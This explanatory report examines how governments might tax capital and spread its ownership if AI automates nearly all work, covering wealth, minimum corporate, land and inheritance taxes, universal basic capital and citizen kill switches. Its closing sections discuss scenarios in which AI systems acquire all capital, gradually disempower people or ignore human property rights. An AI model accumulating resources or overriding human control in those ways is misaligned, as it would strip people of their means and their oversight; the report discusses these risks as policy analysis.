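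Zvi Mowshowitz is less worried about enforcement on Earth. He argues in *Dos Capital* that a wealth tax would be quite feasible there if the major powers wanted one. They could limit the movement of assets abroad through capital controls and force weaker countries to go along. He does not see how anyone could collect a tax from the owner of a distant galaxy, however. He also doubts the major powers would want a wealth tax, since voters who no longer matter to the economy or the military may not decide what those powers do.

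The capital controls he mentions would stop the investor in the two-country example, and export controls on AI chips already limit where companies can build some of the most valuable machines. These controls would not help against a rival that reinvests more of its own output. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on whether the United States, China and a few other large economies can agree, and much less on small islands with low tax rates.

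### Taxing owners where they live

All three of Trammell and Patel's reasons concern source-based taxes, which governments levy where the capital is. A residence-based tax depends on where the owner lives or holds citizenship. An American who builds a robot factory in the desert or in orbit still owes US tax on the income, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they earn their money. Trammell and Patel themselves assume that people care a great deal about where they live, which is a reason to expect a residence-based tax to be harder to avoid.

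FATCA was a step in this direction. The US government only needed to know which Americans owned the money in Switzerland. It could then demand payment from the owners, who mostly lived within its reach, without bringing the money home. Taxing fortunes this way still requires valuing private companies and tracing who is behind foreign trusts and holding companies. Better monitoring by AI could help with both.

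Owners can move too. Mowshowitz's rule of thumb is that most rich people put up with high income taxes but flee wealth taxes and take their capital with them. He gave it in January 2026, while criticizing a proposed California wealth tax on billionaires, and offered no figures. A US state is also unusually easy to leave. Americans who want to escape a federal tax have to give up their citizenship, and the government can tax them when they do.

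Extreme concentration of wealth would make emigration a bigger problem than it is now. If ten people own half of a country's taxable wealth in equal parts, each departure removes 5 percent of the tax base. A tax haven could then take half the tax base by attracting those ten people, even if their factories stayed where they were. Trusts and foundations, which Trammell and Patel expect to own a growing share of wealth, can change their legal home more easily than a family can.

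Capital flight is a strong objection to a tax on machines but a considerably weaker one to a tax on their owners, at least in a large country that starts before its richest citizens have left. But a residence-based tax sends the revenue to the countries where the owners live. Poor countries that host foreign-owned factories or mines would need source-based taxes to get a share, and Trammell and Patel expect competition to erode those taxes.

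### What governments have agreed so far

The closest thing to a global capital tax is the OECD's minimum tax on corporate profits, known as Pillar Two. It applies to multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million and aims to make them pay at least 15 percent in every country. If a subsidiary earns €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5 percent, the parent company's home country can collect the missing €10 million. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the group operates can. The haven then gives up revenue without becoming more attractive to large companies.

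According to *The Mirage of Mobile Capital*, rich countries first intended Pillar Two as a modest tightening of their rules against tax avoidance, and it became a global effort to curb tax competition only in 2021. More than 140 countries supported the wider OECD plan. The United States withdrew its support in January 2025. That June, the US Treasury announced an understanding with the other G7 countries to exempt American companies (Kirchner, *US exceptionalism without the exceptionalism*, 2025). In return, it asked Congress to drop a retaliatory tax on foreign investment in the United States. The OECD completed a deal in January 2026 that exempts US multinationals from the minimum tax.

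The episode partly supports Mowshowitz, since one large economy changed a worldwide agreement by threatening its partners, though it did so to weaken the tax. The exemption also covers many of the leading AI companies, whose profits would matter most in Trammell and Patel's scenario.

The Windfall Trust proposes to build on the OECD plan anyway. It would gradually raise the minimum rate for the largest and most profitable multinationals above the rates most countries charge, perhaps to 25 percent, and let each country set its own rates for smaller firms. It roughly estimates that a 25 percent minimum would raise at least an additional $400 billion a year.

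It would also expand Pillar One, the stalled half of the OECD plan, which lets countries tax part of a company's profit according to where its customers are. A company with revenue of €100 billion and profit of €30 billion has €20 billion of profit above a 10 percent margin. Pillar One would assign a quarter of that, €5 billion, to the countries where the company sells. A country with a tenth of the company's sales could tax €500 million of the profit. The Windfall Trust suggests raising the share from a quarter to as much as a half.

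Taxing profits according to where sales are made is a promising response to capital flight, because a company can move its robots more easily than its customers. It would work less well if AI companies sold mainly to other AI companies, which could also move. The proposal also only partly serves Trammell and Patel's aim, since its rates rise with the size of the company and not with the wealth of the owner. A giant company owned mostly by pension funds could face a higher rate than a small private one owned by a single billionaire. The Windfall Trust concedes that companies would try to split to stay in lower brackets, and that current politics make the plan unlikely. It hopes that an AI-driven crisis would change what governments consider possible.

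In a 2024 report for Brazil's presidency of the G20, the French economist Gabriel Zucman proposed a minimum tax on rich people instead of companies. Billionaires who pay less than 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year would pay the difference. He estimated that this would raise $200 billion to $250 billion a year from about 3,000 people. G20 leaders agreed that November to cooperate on taxing the very rich but did not adopt his plan. In February 2025, the French National Assembly passed a national version for fortunes above €100 million. The Senate rejected it in June, and the Assembly voted down another attempt in October. Zucman's tax applies to owners wherever their capital is, so it avoids much of the relocation problem. But at 2 percent, it would do as little as Piketty's original schedule to stop the largest fortunes from diverging.

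Some critics oppose any tax harmonization. *The Tax Cartel*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that the economic case for it is weak and that the OECD plan and a proposed UN tax convention move decisions from national governments to less accountable institutions. Accountability would be a greater concern for the agreement Trammell and Patel have in mind, which would need power over the world's largest economies. But if capital earned nearly all income and could move freely, tax competition would also take a decision away from voters, because no country could keep a high rate for long.

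### Land and natural resources

Governments could avoid capital flight by taxing things that nobody can move, such as land. A land tax also does not reduce the amount of land. Followers of the 19th-century economist Henry George have long favored land taxes for these reasons. Trammell and Patel agree that natural resources should be taxed at higher rates than machines, although it is often hard to separate the value of land from that of improvements such as irrigation.

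Trammell and Patel object that a tax on natural resources could not raise enough to limit inequality. If the most anyone will pay to use an acre is $100 a year, nobody will want to own it once the yearly tax exceeds $100. Revenue therefore cannot exceed the income that natural resources earn, which they put at about 5 percent of world income. Including urban land would raise the limit for now, but much of that land is valuable because it is close to other people. Trammell and Patel expect this advantage to disappear if capital becomes perfectly mobile. Alex Imas similarly said on Patel's podcast in June 2026 that a land tax would not pay for the programs under discussion.

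Suppose the income Gini coefficient reached 0.95, which Trammell and Patel consider possible, and a government collected the full 5 percent and paid it out equally. If resources belonged to the same people as other capital, the coefficient would fall only to about 0.90. But if output grew twentyfold and the population stayed the same, the payments would equal today's total income, which would be enough to end poverty. This supports Mowshowitz's view that governments should tax natural resources for revenue even though the tax would not solve inequality.

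The limit may also rise eventually. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources to earn nearly all income if people ever fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, because land would then be the scarce input. But they think their share of income could stay low for a long time before that.

### Inequality between countries

Natural resources offer poor countries limited protection. American companies are building data centers in the Gulf states because of their oil, and a few other countries may benefit similarly. But even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, their share of global income would probably not exceed 5 percent for a long time. They also don't own all of their own resources; according to Trammell and Patel, foreigners own about half of South Africa's.

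A country without much capital could try to buy some before returns rise. In June 2026, Trammell urged developing countries to start investing in global AI growth immediately, through national funds or by helping citizens buy shares. He gave this priority over retraining workers because AI could arrive quickly, but he would still retrain them in case it does not. Imas described a more hopeful possibility, in which freely available models stay only months behind the best ones and companies everywhere can use them. This would help poor countries less once machines also do physical work, because those countries would still be short of robots and factories.

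A progressive tax within each rich country would do little for people elsewhere, because governments would distribute the revenue to their own citizens. Pillar One, which would give other countries the right to tax only a quarter of the largest companies' excess profits, has already stalled because the United States objected. Trammell and Patel conclude that redistribution between countries would be even more valuable after full automation than it is today, but that hoping for it is "even more utopian" than hoping for a global tax.

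## Inheritance taxes, spending rules and shared ownership of capital

Because a yearly tax on capital would slow growth and be hard to enforce across borders, Trammell and Patel also look for other ways to keep fortunes from growing more unequal. One is to tax wealth when it passes to the next generation.

### Taxing inheritances

Trammell and Patel propose taxing large bequests and subsidizing small ones, perhaps on top of a "baby bonus" for every child. They argue that people care less, on average, about money they leave to their heirs than about money they expect to spend themselves, so a tax on bequests should do less to discourage saving than a tax on the capital or consumption of the living. They cite research by the economists Wojciech Kopczuk and Joseph Lupton suggesting that about half of bequeathed wealth is left over because people died sooner than they had planned for. They do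 not rely on the usual defense of inheritance taxes, that heirs did nothing to earn the money, because after full automation hardly anyone's income would reflect merit.

Inheritance would also matter more after full automation. A young person with no money can now work and save, but a child's wealth would then depend on how much the parents had per child and how much they passed on. A family that squandered its capital could almost never recover. A baby bonus would give the children of such families a start, though it would also favor large families. Trammell and Patel note that if governments permanently capped inequality, the future might belong to the people with the most children.

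The argument that inheritance taxes discourage saving less than capital taxes do is weakest for the fortunes that matter most. Trammell and Patel predict that wealth will end up with unusually patient people who use trusts to stop their heirs from spending it. These people care about the distant future far more than the average parent does, and little of what they leave behind is accidental, so a tax on bequests might discourage their saving almost as much as a tax on capital would.

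In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that taxing people at death has some advantages over taxing them every year. But he does not expect the very rich, or any AI systems that own property, to die in a world with such advanced technology, so there may be no inheritances to tax. Trammell and Patel raise the same possibility when they mention ancestors who keep control of their wealth because they never die.

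Longer lives would weaken the inheritance tax well before anyone became immortal. The two fortunes from earlier grow at 12 and 10 percent a year. If they change hands every 30 years, a 42 percent tax on the faster-growing one each time cancels its lead. If they change hands every 60 years, the rate has to be 66 percent. If an owner lived for 300 years, the lead would grow to more than 200 to one, and the rate would have to exceed 99 percent. A government could collect the tax every 30 years whether or not the owner had died, but it would then be a wealth tax with long gaps between payments, and would discourage saving as other wealth taxes do.

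### A minimum rate of spending

American charitable foundations generally have to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel suggest a similar rule for individuals, applied either every year or over a lifetime, with a cap on what they can leave to heirs. If the government confiscated whatever people failed to spend, this would amount to a 100 percent tax on saving above a limit. They call the idea "somewhat ham-fisted", but they like that it is simple and that politicians would not have to call it a tax.

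The minimum spending rate would have to be far above 5 percent. A fortune of $100 billion that earns 30 percent a year still grows by 25 percent if its owner spends 5 percent of it. To hold its growth to 10 percent, the owner would have to spend $20 billion a year. A 20 percent wealth tax would slow its growth just as much, but the government could give the $20 billion to other people, while under a spending rule the owner could waste it on palaces.

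Mowshowitz expects the rule to cause enormous waste and doubts that anyone could say what counts as spending. Trammell and Patel concede in a footnote that some owners would "spend" on things close to investment, such as research. Letting people meet the requirement by giving to charity would reduce the waste, but foundations can accumulate wealth too, so their rules would also have to become much stricter.

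For people at the other end of the distribution, Trammell and Patel consider a maximum rate of spending. In a world without wages, someone who used up their capital would leave themselves and their descendants with nothing to live on. Social Security is already a little like such a limit, because Americans cannot withdraw their benefits while they are young. They think a limit might be necessary if governments did not redistribute in other ways.

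### Opening private markets to small investors

Unequal returns also widen the gap. To narrow the differences in returns, Trammell and Patel propose that governments give banks more freedom to invest their customers' deposits, which would let small savers pool their money and earn what large investors earn. They also propose stronger deposit insurance to protect the savers, though this would implicitly subsidize the banks.

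Governments could also get fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public by loosening the rules for public companies, tightening them for private ones, or taxing the two differently. Trammell and Patel cite an extreme version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed merging the leading AI projects into one or a few publicly traded companies that governments would regulate like utilities. Without such pressure, extreme inequality could make companies less willing to go public, because if a few people owned nearly everything, a company would gain little by raising money from everyone else.

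By June 2026, Trammell sounded less worried. He told Patel that it was "already not that hard" for people to invest across the whole economy, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long. He also thought AI could reduce the cost of the disclosures that public companies must make.

Anthropic went public that November and raised a record $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*). The company set aside up to 20 percent of the shares for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Other Americans should gain some exposure to the company over time through index funds and retirement accounts (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*).

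But these investors bought in late. Trammell and Patel point out that young companies often grow fastest while still private, when most of the gains go to founders, early employees and private investors. And about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so better investment opportunities don't help them.

Widely held shares might ease a conflict between equality and safety. Patel hoped that AI models would become a commodity, with many competing suppliers, so no company could keep most of the gains. Trammell replied that a company with a comfortable lead has more room to slow down for safety, and that its profits could still reach many people if the public owned its shares.

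### Cash, shares and kill switches

People with nothing to invest need someone to give them either income or assets. In their June 2026 article, Trammell and Ho compare ways of distributing money, leaving aside how governments would raise it and how much they would raise. They think the proposals differ mainly in how much control citizens get over the capital that produces their income. The table lists the proposals from least control to most.

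| Scheme | What citizens get | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of capital | Owners keeping up the custom among themselves |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | A state that can tax companies and keeps paying |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares the state owns | A state that keeps paying |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Courts that protect shareholders |
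| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines they can shut down themselves | Switches that nobody can disable |

A sovereign wealth fund collects dividends even if a company moves abroad, which partly solves the problem of capital flight. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps pay for public services. Under universal basic capital, citizens receive dividends and vote as shareholders without going through the state. Trammell and Ho add, however, that a democratic government that voted its fund's shares aggressively might give citizens more influence than millions of small, scattered shareholdings would.

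Kill switches would be a substitute for strikes. Citizens could stop production by turning off their machines, as workers can now by staying at home. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that badly installed switches in critical infrastructure would be immensely risky. They include it mainly to show how far direct control could go.

Governments could also hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why assets might be better:

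- People might save too little or invest badly, because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state to look after them.
- Wide ownership protects everyone, since a few very rich people could use self-replicating drones to gain political power. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' view that widespread gun ownership protects neighbors as well as owners.
- The state may be able to do the job more cheaply. One large fund can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors, and can vote all its shares together.

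The worry about bad decisions is a reason to give people shares that they cannot easily sell, while the savings from scale are a reason to use a state fund, which leaves power with the government.

A one-time grant of capital would not keep ownership widely shared for long. Suppose citizens receive a fifth of all capital and spend enough of the income that their holdings grow by 5 percent a year, while the rest grows by 12 percent. After 50 years, their holdings would be about 11 times as large but make up only 1 percent of all capital, so citizens would have almost no influence as shareholders.

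Mowshowitz would accept that outcome if the political order were stable. He thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort, and he would happily take a thousand times his present wealth even if other people owned galaxies. Patel sees such inequality as a problem in itself. Mowshowitz grants that people are often right to fear inequality, because wealth leads to power.

Alex Imas raised a similar concern about basic income on Patel's podcast, saying that people who depend on a check are at the mercy of whoever holds office. Shares would be safer in this respect, but a government could pick the wrong companies, and shares would not help someone who loses a job in the next six months. He therefore expects governments to combine several policies.

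The risk of picking the wrong companies is one reason to buy shares across the whole market. It also supports Trammell's preference for using a broad tax to buy shares over expropriating one famous company, which would make everyone's income depend on that company's success.

Even people who own a large part of a company may have no control over it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes how Anthropic divided its votes before going public. The shares it sells to the public can never carry more than 49.9 percent of the vote, however many it sells. A single share, held through a company the seven co-founders own, carries the other 50.1 percent on almost every matter, and a separate trust elects most of the board. A government that bought Anthropic's public shares for its citizens would get them a share of the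 profits but no way to outvote the founders. Such arrangements are becoming more common. In 2025, 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades.

Trammell and Patel say that if wide ownership gives citizens no real power, "we might as well go fully communist". The state could own all capital, invest it together, earn higher returns because of its scale, and share the income equally. They do not think this would require central planning, because AI entrepreneurs could compete while the state owned the capital they used. People would still decide what to buy and how to vote. Private fortunes could no longer diverge, but everyone's income would depend on who controlled the state.

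### Whether voters would keep control

Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become politically easier as long as democracy lasts. In that case, they hope governments could equalize income from capital without setting precedents that threaten personal rights.

They acknowledge an argument that democracy would not last. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have linked the spread of democracy to industrialization, which gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could organize. If AI takes that power away, workers may also lose political power. A ruling elite with a robot army could also put down revolts more easily.

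Trammell and Patel see no hope of preserving democracy by steering technology so that workers stay indispensable, because rising wages would make it more and more profitable to build machines that replace people. They suggest that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, as when a disgruntled worker threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him. They do not recommend this, but they think that "with some imagination" a society could spread power widely without endangering everyone. They compare this to going to the gym, which people took up when their work stopped keeping them fit.

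Trammell and Ho add that rich countries already support the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose labor has little market value. But most of the people who pay for pensions still work and expect to need a pension themselves. After full automation, the owners of capital would not have that reason to keep paying.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit challenged the essay's premise in a comment. He had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that economies, cultures and states could drift away from human interests without any sudden AI takeover, until people can no longer command resources or influence events. In the comment, he wrote that states depend on people for much more than economic labor, since people also do the state's thinking, serve in its army and police, and can revolt or vote. He expects AI to reduce this dependence in every area at roughly the same time as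 the labor share falls.

Kulveit also rejected the virus example, arguing that a virus would kill people but do little damage to a state that runs on machines, and that a government that felt threatened by its citizens would have a reason to control them more tightly. This reply is convincing against the virus example but less so against kill switches, which shut down machines and leave people unharmed. But citizens would have to get the switches while they still had power, and then stop the state from removing them.

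Others share some of his concerns about democracy. According to the notes for a 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, loyal AI officials and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive, because rulers would no longer need human supporters. Trammell told Patel in June that rules reserving lawmaking and the courts for humans are probably transitional, since more efficient AI-run political systems would tend to outcompete the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that democratic control should remain feasible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's, for assuming that technology will keep advancing without interruption, which Trammell and Patel's scenario also assumes. If AI seriously damaged economies and governments, the damage might also slow AI down.

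Kulveit's other main objection is that AI systems will probably end up owning the capital. He relies on Beren Millidge, who doubts in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that people could live indefinitely off a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all of it at the start. In Kulveit's summary, rapid change keeps creating new forms of capital, and AI systems will know better than people which ones to buy. Trammell and Patel expect people to have AI systems invest for them, which would remove this disadvantage as long as the systems serve their owners faithfully.

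If AI systems could own property, their wealth could grow faster than that of even the most patient human investors, because an AI system that needs no food, housing or vacations could reinvest nearly all it earns. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Trammell and Patel discuss charitable trusts as future owners of capital but not AI systems. He thinks it would be hard for AI systems to do business if they could not own property, but that letting them own it would allow them to acquire all the capital. If AI systems did own capital, taxes on things like housing and health care would make matters worse, since only people would pay them.

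Some critics doubt that property rights would survive. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares holding up a legal title against a superintelligent AI to waving an index card that says "I OWN YOU" at the sea. Patel answers that the essay assumes property rights survive and explores only what follows if AI brings about a world of capital-driven growth in which Piketty's model holds. That is a fair reply when the question is how unequal such a world would be, but it does less to defend the remedies. If AI systems or a hostile government ignored legal ownership, the shares that citizens received under universal basic capital would be worthless, as would those held by billionaires.

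If citizens lose leverage as their labor loses value, their best chance to secure shares, votes or switches is while governments still need that labor. Trammell and Ho also urge people to use the technical options for spreading control before the politically feasible options "begin to shrink".
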